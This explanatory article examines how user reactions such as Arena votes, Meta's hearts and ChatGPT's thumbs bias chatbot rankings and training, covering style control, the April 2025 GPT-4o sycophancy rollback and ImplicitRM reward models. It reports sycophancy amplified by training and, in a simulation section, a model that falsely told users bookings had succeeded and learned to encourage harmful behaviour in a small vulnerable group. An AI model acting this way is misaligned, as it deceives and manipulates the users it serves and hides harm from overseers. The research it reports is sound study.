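with length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Dividing by the total makes a gap of 20 tokens count for a lot between replies of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) and for little between replies of 520 and 500 (0.02). LMSYS then normalises the differences so that the weights are comparable.

A logistic regression estimates the models' strengths and the features' weights together. Suppose two models win equally often overall, but each tends to win when its reply is longer. The regression gives them the same strength and gives length a positive weight. If a model wins because it always writes more than its rivals, its estimated strength falls once the regression includes length.

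The first set of weights below is from August 2024. The second is from April 2025, when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the regression.

| Feature | Weight, August 2024 | Weight, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | Not included | −0.004 |

If the features were normalised in the usual way, so that one unit is a standard deviation, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's wins 56% of the time. A one standard deviation increase in the use of lists raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 50.8%.

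Even small weights on length and formatting can change a close ranking. Controlling for these features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Style control doesn't prove that length itself wins votes. The regression estimates each model's average strength over all prompts, but a model's better replies may also be its longer ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reply that works through a problem step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would attribute some of the votes for that reasoning to length. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and proposes randomised trials to measure the effect.

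LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported in July 2025 that the weights had been fairly stable over time, but they don't apply to every kind of comparison. In August 2025, the site stopped using style control by default for assistants with web search because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents using behavioural signals such as file downloads and retries. The weights above come from votes, so they don't measure how style affects these signals.

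In 2026 Arena also found an order bias in people. When it turned some ordinary chats into comparisons, voters favoured the model on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena corrected for each bias by adding a term to the regression.

Liu (2026) tested whether length is only a sign of a stronger model, using 98,000 votes from a dataset Arena released. The analysis used 11 text features and ignored the replies' meaning. Given a random winning reply and a random losing one, these features ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the strongest predictor.

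When Liu considered only models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent advantage of long replies therefore seems to come from stronger models writing more. Together, the features still ranked the winner higher 58.5% of the time, which is better than chance. Liu's and LMSYS's weights aren't directly comparable, because they measure length differently and include different features, but in both analyses length helps when models are of similar strength.

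People comparing replies in the middle of their own conversations also prefer longer ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat app that sometimes invites users to compare a reply from their current model with one from another model, hiding the models' names until they choose. This choice is closer to an engagement signal than an Arena vote is, though the app still prompts users to make it. A reply that was 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The figures probably don't add up to 100% because users could also rate both replies as good or both as bad.

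When Scale AI controlled for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both models tended to write long replies.

Longer replies may deserve some of this success, since extra information can be useful to the person who asked. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues studied AI judges and separated the amount of information in a reply, which grows with length, from qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness. Neither Arena nor Scale AI combined its votes with an accuracy check, so their results show that longer replies tend to get more approval but not how much of that approval is unearned.

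People's preference for longer replies also seems to have a limit. The paid raters in Hosking and colleagues' research preferred longer replies until the text began to repeat itself. They marked more factual errors in very short and very long replies than in medium-length ones.

### The health-coaching logs

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, ran a pilot study of a working product, an assistant that gives advice based on data from wearable devices. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars.

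Replies rated four or five stars averaged 2,123 characters, about two-thirds longer than the 1,275-character average for replies rated one or two stars. But across all 280 ratings, the correlation between length and stars was only 0.07, so length accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in stars. In a sample of this size, a correlation that small is consistent with no relationship.

The two results are compatible because the averages compare only the ends of the scale. The mean rating was above four stars, so probably few replies got one or two stars, and a handful of very short ones could have produced most of the gap.

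Nobody varied the length of the replies while keeping their content the same, so other differences could also explain the gap. For example, when the assistant successfully used a tool to search the web or run calculations, its replies averaged 4.08 stars, compared with 3.58 when the tool failed. A failed search might both shorten the reply and disappoint the user. Questions that call for detailed answers may also come from users who are more engaged with the product.

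### Lists, bold text, emojis and tone

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models have strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis. The weights for formatting on Arena are tiny, and length may explain part of the difference. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of its regression and 0.031 when it included length, because longer replies tend to contain more lists. A study that counts lists without adjusting for length will therefore overestimate their effect.

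Formatting may also matter most when it is missing. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text in its app, while other models' replies appeared with headings and bold type. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth, but also controlling for length and loading time returned it to ninth. The result therefore depends heavily on which features the regression includes.

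A reward model can pick up such a preference from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, adding less than 1% biased examples was enough to introduce a significant bias. Changing a reply's format is also usually easier than improving its quality, according to the paper.

The evidence on emojis is mixed. Their weight on Arena was slightly negative, and stayed negative when LMArena removed length and formatting from the regression. Arena's visitors may have different tastes from the evaluators in *From Lists to Emojis*, and may react differently to emojis in a technical answer than in a friendly chat.

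LMArena also had a language model classify the tone of each reply. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures exaggerate the effect of tone, because newer models tend to be more capable and more expressive. Cheerful replies still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for model strength, length and formatting, with weights from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one. These weights were far smaller than the one for length.

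Tone can also depend on the question. LMArena's example of a very negative reply dismisses a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply is blunt because the question rests on a false premise, and a more cheerful one could easily have been worse.

In Liu's analysis, a score for sycophantic language had no detectable relationship with winning (p = 0.72). This doesn't contradict the experiments on agreement, because a simple text score can't measure whether a reply endorses the user's view. Arena's prompts also give assistants fewer chances to agree with users, since about a quarter concern coding.

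### Do easily skimmed replies win?

A reply can be easy to skim because it is short, or because headings, lists and bold type help readers find the main point. The evidence suggests that brevity and formatting affect approval differently.

Longer replies generally win more approval, as they did on Arena, in Scale AI's app and, up to a point, with paid raters. Studies of AI summaries and chatbot replies have found that people skip much of the text, so a long reply may win partly because its length suggests effort or knowledge. This fits the finding that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot wrong answers, although none of the voting studies tested this idea.

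Short replies also arrive sooner, but the evidence on whether users prefer faster replies is mixed. OpenAI found that its users did. In the health-coaching pilot, replies that took less than 10 seconds averaged 4.25 stars, and those that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98. But in Scale AI's side-by-side comparisons, users tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load.

Scale AI suggests that users associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. Its comparison also uses replies to the same question, whereas in the health-coaching logs a slow reply may have followed a harder question or a failed tool. Users comparing two replies can read one while waiting for the other, so the wait probably bothers them less than it would in an ordinary chat.

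Layout seems to help slightly. Headings, lists and bold text all have small positive weights on Arena. In Liu's analysis, bold text and paragraph structure were the strongest predictors after word count, but bullet points slightly reduced the chance of winning. Bullet points and paragraph structure mattered more for predicting the winner when the models were evenly matched. The negative result for bullet points may not mean that people dislike them, because estimates for individual features are unstable when the features usually appear together.

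These results only partly support the claim that people prefer replies they can skim. Clear formatting seems to give a reply a small advantage over an equally long one without it, but there is little sign that people choose a shorter reply because it is quicker to read. The votes also can't show whether formatting helps people notice errors or makes them overlook them. Arena and Scale AI counted headings and lists but did not measure how quickly readers found the main point or whether they understood it correctly.

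## What happens to an assistant trained on user reactions?

Training makes an assistant produce more of whatever is rewarded, so a slight preference among users for cheerful or agreeable replies can greatly change the replies they get. The most detailed public evidence from real users is Meta's experiment with heart reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, that differed only in how much predicted hearts counted towards the reward.

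### Meta's experiment with hearts

The reward model for hearts was a classifier that scored the latest reply in a conversation, using up to ten turns as input. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Its average score also predicted how the rate of hearts had changed in live tests of ten earlier versions of the assistant, with a correlation of 0.95, even though Meta had not trained those versions to attract hearts.

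Han and colleagues then trained versions of a larger model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the live test, Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

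| Measure | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate, live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in reply length | Baseline | +1% | −2% |

About 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 19% for the smaller weight and 19% to 37% for the larger. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one user can send many, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The 9.7% rise might not be statistically significant if the analysis accounted for this.

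The paper describes helpfulness as dropping by 4% at weight 0.1 and 16% at weight 0.3, but only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores matter, and these are 0.07 and 0.25. If these gaps held for every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's reply 52% of the time when the other version has weight 0.1, and 56% of the time when it has weight 0.3.

Han and colleagues found that hearts generally correlated with helpfulness, so this drop doesn't show that users give hearts to unhelpful replies. They attribute the trade-off to the three rewards sharing a fixed amount of training. The helpfulness score also predicts annotators' preferences rather than measuring accuracy. The heart classifier was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

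The assistant learned to say goodbye because users often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Both versions whose training counted hearts used "bye" more than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of Meta's examples, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight on hearts answered a string of gibberish messages with repeated goodbyes.

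These goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts. If replies with "bye" get twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total, but the observed increase was 28%. Other closing phrases may add more. Han and colleagues think the main change was in tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new replies as more positive, and they contained more exclamation marks. Length hardly changed, because the researchers had made sure that longer replies didn't score much higher on the heart classifier.

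Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones, so the classifier gave some valid refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of its training data, but this barely helped. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to compensate. The rise in unsafe replies suggests that it did so only partly.

### Which of these effects are bias?

The goodbyes are the clearest case of presentation bias. In the approval formula, a goodbye mainly raises the propensity $\theta(s)$, regardless of the reply's quality. After training, the assistant said goodbye even in conversations that users had not finished.

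Cheerfulness is harder to classify. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people want warmth from the assistant, so many of those hearts may express a real preference. But if someone asks about a medicine and gives a heart to a wrong answer because it sounds kind, its warmth has biased the feedback. Meta didn't check whether the replies that gained hearts were correct, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the 28% reflects real preference and how much reflects bias.

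The drop in follow-up questions could also be good or bad. Some users may find "How can I help you further?" tiresome. But in another of Meta's examples, a user says they are having a bad day, and the baseline's reply asks what is wrong. The reply with the higher heart score leaves out this question and offers reassurance and a list of resources.

Users who dislike refusals object to the refusal itself, not its wording, so their dislike is not presentation bias. Correcting for style would not fix the problem, which reflects a conflict between what users want and what Meta allows.

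Han and colleagues also tested whether ratings of single replies could replace comparisons. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, randomly kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs. This result doesn't rule out a bias caused by who reacts and when, because every reply in the test had a label, whereas users of a live product choose when to react and usually don't.

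### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. They assume that training finds the best balance between earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. If $\beta$ measures how strongly training pursues the reward $r$, the ideal result gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

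$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the reply's probability under the original model, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding up the replies that agree with the false belief, and separately those that correct it, gives

$$\frac{P_\beta(\text{agree})}{P_\beta(\text{correct})}=\frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{correct})}\cdot\frac{E[e^{\beta r}\mid\text{agree}]}{E[e^{\beta r}\mid\text{correct}]}.$$

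Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing replies always score exactly 1 point more than corrections. Training with $\beta=1$ raises the rate of agreement to 40%, $\beta=2$ raises it to 65% and $\beta=3$ to 83%. The users' preference is the same in each case, and only the strength of training differs. The result also depends on how often the original model agrees. If it agrees only 0.1% of the time, training with $\beta=3$ raises the rate to just 2%.

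Weak training increases agreement if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. Strong training favors the few replies with the highest rewards, which can reverse the effect. Suppose corrections all get a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing replies get −1 and the other 10% get 3. Agreeing replies average −0.6, so weak training makes agreement rarer. Stronger training, with $\beta=1$, more than doubles the odds of agreement because it concentrates on the 10% that get 3.

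Picking the best of several replies has a similar effect. If a fifth of a model's replies agree with the user and the reward model always scores those highest, the best of four will agree 59% of the time, since $1-0.8^4=0.59$. Meta picked from four candidates this way over roughly 10,000 training steps.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward back to the raters whose choices trained it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward favours agreement if the log-odds of raters preferring an agreeing reply to a correction average above zero. Winning a majority of votes isn't enough, because a few strongly preferred corrections can outweigh a widespread but mild preference for agreement. Suppose an agreeing reply beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth, much clearer one only 1% of the time. The agreeing reply wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average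 log-odds are slightly below zero, so weak training would reduce agreement.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, while the corrections scored higher on the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets made agreement more common on the first group of prompts and rarer on the second.

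These were general reward models, not ones trained on a product's logs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer a reply that shares it. Users who press thumbs-up are always rating replies to their own prompts, whereas a company can give annotators prompts that other people wrote. The conjecture bears directly on the use of engagement signals, but the researchers did not test it.

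According to the theory, training amplifies agreement that the original model already produces. Researchers disagree about how much of it the original model produces. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Perez and colleagues that found sycophancy in pretrained models and a later analysis that did not find it in OpenAI's models.

A style can also spread without being rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before their reward model scored them, so it could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. Correcting the reward alone may therefore not fix the assistant's behaviour.

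### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they started returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

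In its longer account, from 2 May, OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

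Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores it 1 point below. The frank reply has the higher total as long as the thumbs reward has less than half the weight of the primary one. Above that, the flattering reply scores higher, even though the primary reward hasn't changed. OpenAI did not publish its weights or report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

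Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite cause in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

However, the April reward can't be the whole explanation, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and company leaders had been getting emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

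User preferences may have shaped those earlier versions as well. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. According to people involved, early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. This account is second-hand and based on anonymous sources, but it fits Meta's finding that user reactions mainly changed the tone.

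OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

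The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says in its post that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

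### Selecting a version by A/B test

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe how OpenAI chose the April version. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The company then tested these with some of its users. The version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

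Choosing between versions of an assistant with an A/B test can favour flattery even if no reward model is trained on users' reactions. Random assignment makes the groups of users alike, so the test gives a fair estimate of which version gets more approval. But it can't show whether the approval came from better answers or more flattering ones.

Suppose a company picks whichever of five candidate assistants gets the most approval, and that accuracy and flattery vary independently and influence approval equally. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in both accuracy and flattery. If flattery has twice the influence, the winner will on average be about 1.0 above the mean in flattery and only 0.5 in accuracy. The company gets a more accurate assistant in both cases, so the added flattery is easy to miss. If each winner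 becomes the starting point for the next set of candidates, the flattery can build up over several releases.

Choosing among five versions has less influence than training, which compares replies many thousands of times. OpenAI's update went through both, so its history can't show how much each contributed.

Nie and colleagues describe character chatbots that went through 15 versions. Meta released eight of these after the public launch, and seven of the eight increased engagement in A/B tests. The share of replies with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% in the first version to about 60% in the last. Positive sentiment isn't the same as flattery, though, and selection by engagement may have had little to do with the increase, because annotators' preferences were the main reward in training.

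On prompts from live users, Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. The version then failed its A/B test on real users, with use per active user falling by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. The test showed that the reward model's scores did not match what users liked, but an A/B test cannot detect when users like the wrong thing.

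### When only a few users reward bad advice

The harm may also affect too few people to change an average. Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the Llama model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, without using a separate reward model.

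Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, simulated users who wanted support for things like drug use or violence rewarded the model for giving it, and the model learned to encourage them. When users asked about politics, it agreed with their views, even extreme ones. In a third scenario, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users rewarded this false reply, whatever its tone, because they couldn't check it.

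The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to encourage it in those users while giving suitable advice to nearly everyone else. It recognised the 2% from background details. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report the same result without that description.

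An A/B test would hardly detect such a change. If all of those users switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the overall approval rate would rise by two percentage points, which would look like an improvement to the company. The model trained with 2% susceptible users also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

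The simulation shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist. It doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful advice, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined the feedback and chose scenarios in which they expected problems. They say the scenario in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice is unrealistic. But they found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not specific to the first model they used.

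### What companies have changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Its first statement had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also increased daily return visits, so if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by whether users came back, it could favour the same kind of model again.

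In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and quicker to push back against delusional thinking. A comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman later called for "better use of user signals".

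Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now pick a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. A user who picks a friendly style states a preference about tone without approving any particular answer. That choice is better evidence of what the user wants than a thumbs-up, which mixes opinions of the tone and the content.

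At Meta, Nie and colleagues concluded that models predicting user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Besides the surge of thumbs-up at goodbyes, they found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict the reaction from the type of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality. The predictions also depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, so a poor reply could score well because it followed a good one.

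## Can propensity correction make a reward model favour correct replies?

A company could correct user reactions before using them as a direct reward, as search engineers do with clicks, instead of giving up on that use as Nie and colleagues did. Several research groups published reward models in 2026 that make this correction, and in simulations these models predict what users like much better than models trained on uncorrected reactions. But a log of reactions doesn't contain enough information to predict which replies are correct, so someone also has to check at least some replies for correctness.

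### How ImplicitRM works

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, introduced ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on behaviour such as copying. Their starting point is that a user who doesn't copy a reply may still have liked it. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they seldom copy casual chat, however much they enjoy it. The method treats a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no variables:

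$$Y = Y^{*}\,T.$$

$Y$ is 1 if the user copies the reply, $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user likes it, and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to react. This puts every reply in one of four groups.

| Group | User likes the reply | User is disposed to react | Copy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
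| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

A copied reply must belong to the first group, while an uncopied one could belong to any of the other three. ImplicitRM estimates which with two small networks on top of the same frozen language model. One outputs $p$, the probability that the user likes the reply, and the other outputs $t$, the probability that the user is disposed to react. Training repeats these steps:

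1. Calculate $p$ and $t$ for each reply in a batch.
2. For each uncopied reply, calculate the probability of each remaining group. The chance of no copy is $1-pt$, so the chance that the user liked the reply but stayed passive is $p(1-t)/(1-pt)$. The chance that the user was ready to react but disliked it is $(1-p)t/(1-pt)$.
3. Train the preference network, using 1 as the target for copied replies and the first of these probabilities for uncopied ones.
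4. Train the propensity network in the same way, using the second probability for uncopied replies.

If $p$ is 0.6 and $t$ is 0.3, an uncopied reply counts as 51% liked, rather than the 0% it would get in naive training. The procedure resembles the expectation-maximisation that Agarwal and colleagues used for trust bias. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are right, but the proof doesn't show that training will find the right ones.

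### Results on simulated feedback

The researchers used three public datasets of rated replies: helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall scores from UltraFeedback and harmfulness ratings from PKU-SafeRLHF. They converted the ratings into "liked" and "disliked" labels, then hid some of the likes to imitate users who don't react. The table shows how well each method recovered the original labels on unaltered test data. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every reply.

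| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, counting every uncopied reply as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Plain IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best other method on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain IPS helped little because the version in this test still counted uncopied replies as disliked. The best competing methods all allowed for wrong labels among these replies and came within 0.05 of ImplicitRM. Most of the improvement over naive training therefore did not require estimating a separate propensity for each reply.

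R² also exaggerates the problem with naive training. Suppose users like half of all replies and copy 10% of those. A naive model that separates the two kinds perfectly would predict 0.1 for the liked replies and 0 for the rest, giving an R² of −0.62. But reinforcement learning mostly depends on which of several replies scores higher, and this model would score every liked reply above every reply users didn't like.

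Some of the gain seems to reach the assistant. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5 with each reward model, its safety score on HarmBench, a set of attempts to elicit harmful replies, was 92.6% with ImplicitRM and 83.8% with naive training. The other two tests gave similar results. However, all three tests measured only whether the assistant refused harmful requests, as judged by another language model. An assistant could therefore get a perfect score while giving wrong answers to ordinary questions.

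The simulated users were also much simpler than real ones. According to the paper's appendix, the chance of a reaction depended only on whether the reply had a positive label, not on its tone, length or topic. The researchers then hid or restored likes at random to reach a chosen rate. The simulation therefore left out the difference between factual questions and casual chat that motivated the method, and a warm reply could not attract extra reactions.

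The researchers varied the share of liked replies that were copied, from 10% to 90%, and ImplicitRM did best throughout. Real reactions can be far rarer. At Meta, about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so if users liked half of all messages, they gave a heart to only about 0.2% of the ones they liked.

Another limit is that ImplicitRM always counts a copy as approval. In the approval formula for assistant replies, this amounts to setting $\epsilon^{-}$ to zero, where $\epsilon^{-}$ is the chance that a user who is ready to react approves of a wrong reply. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception for future work, but people may also copy a reply to check it or to show someone a mistake. More importantly, the target is what the user likes, so if a user likes a wrong answer and copies it, ImplicitRM treats the copy as proof of a good reply. HelpSteer has a separate correctness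 rating, but the experiments used the helpfulness rating.

### What happens if the two estimators change places?

ImplicitRM predicts a copy with probability $pt$. The log-likelihood of one reply's feedback is therefore

$$Y\log(pt)+(1-Y)\log(1-pt).$$

Swapping $p$ and $t$ leaves this unchanged, because $pt=tp$. The training steps are symmetrical too, since the swap exchanges the targets of the preference and propensity networks. Both networks have the same design and receive the same features, so every solution has an equally good counterpart in which the "preference" network has learned who reacts and the "propensity" network has learned what people like.

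The following example shows why this matters for sycophancy. Copy rates are the product of one factor for correctness and one for warmth.

| Reply | Correctness factor | Warmth factor | Copy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and warm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 48% |
| Correct and plain | 0.8 | 0.3 | 24% |
| Wrong and warm | 0.4 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Wrong and plain | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12% |

Two explanations fit the log exactly. Users may prefer correct replies but react more readily to warm ones, or they may prefer warm replies but react more readily to correct ones. A reward model based on the first explanation would favour correct replies, while one based on the second would favour warm ones.

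The exchange is only one of many possibilities. An 18% copy rate fits $p=0.6$ with $t=0.3$, $p=0.9$ with $t=0.2$, or $p=0.18$ with $t=1$, which is the naive reading. Each pair is stable under ImplicitRM's training steps, because the average target for each network equals its current output. If the two networks started identical, they would stay identical and both settle at the square root of the copy rate, about 0.42. Sorting replies by that number gives the same order as sorting by copy rate, so the correction would not change which replies win. In practice the networks start from different random weights, which breaks the tie but gives no reason to expect the right outcome.

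Statisticians face the same problem when some positive cases are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls it "ill-defined", because a low chance of being positive and a low chance of being labelled explain a missing label equally well. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) proved in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* that the data can determine the two functions if both are logistic, meaning that each applies $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the features. Even then, the data can't show which function is which. The researchers had to assume that a particular one had larger weights, and nothing about users guarantees this.

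Another way to break the symmetry is to give the propensity model fewer features, as in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018). A company could let propensity depend on the topic and the stage of the conversation but not on the reply's wording. The model would then count any effect of warmth as preference, even when people react more often to warm replies without liking them better than plain ones.

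Logging thumbs-down as well as thumbs-up doesn't solve the problem. If 1,000 replies get 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, half of the replies may have been good, with 2% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users reacting, or 80% may have been good, with reaction rates of 1.25% and 10%. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, ran into this ambiguity at Cisco when they tried to estimate an assistant's overall quality from simulated thumbs ratings. Their models were wrong by 22 to 33 percentage points without outside information, and by 4 to 13 points once they added rough prior estimates of how often thumbs-up arrive and by how much thumbs-down outnumber them.

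They say that a company can learn both facts from its own feedback. In the example above, though, the two explanations produce the same counts, so the counts alone can't show which is correct. The prior must also include an assumption about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users react.

The simulation probably helped ImplicitRM do so well even though preference and propensity are so hard to separate. Every liked reply was equally likely to be copied, so copy rates alone were enough to rank the replies correctly. Real logs in which style affects reactions would be a much harder test.

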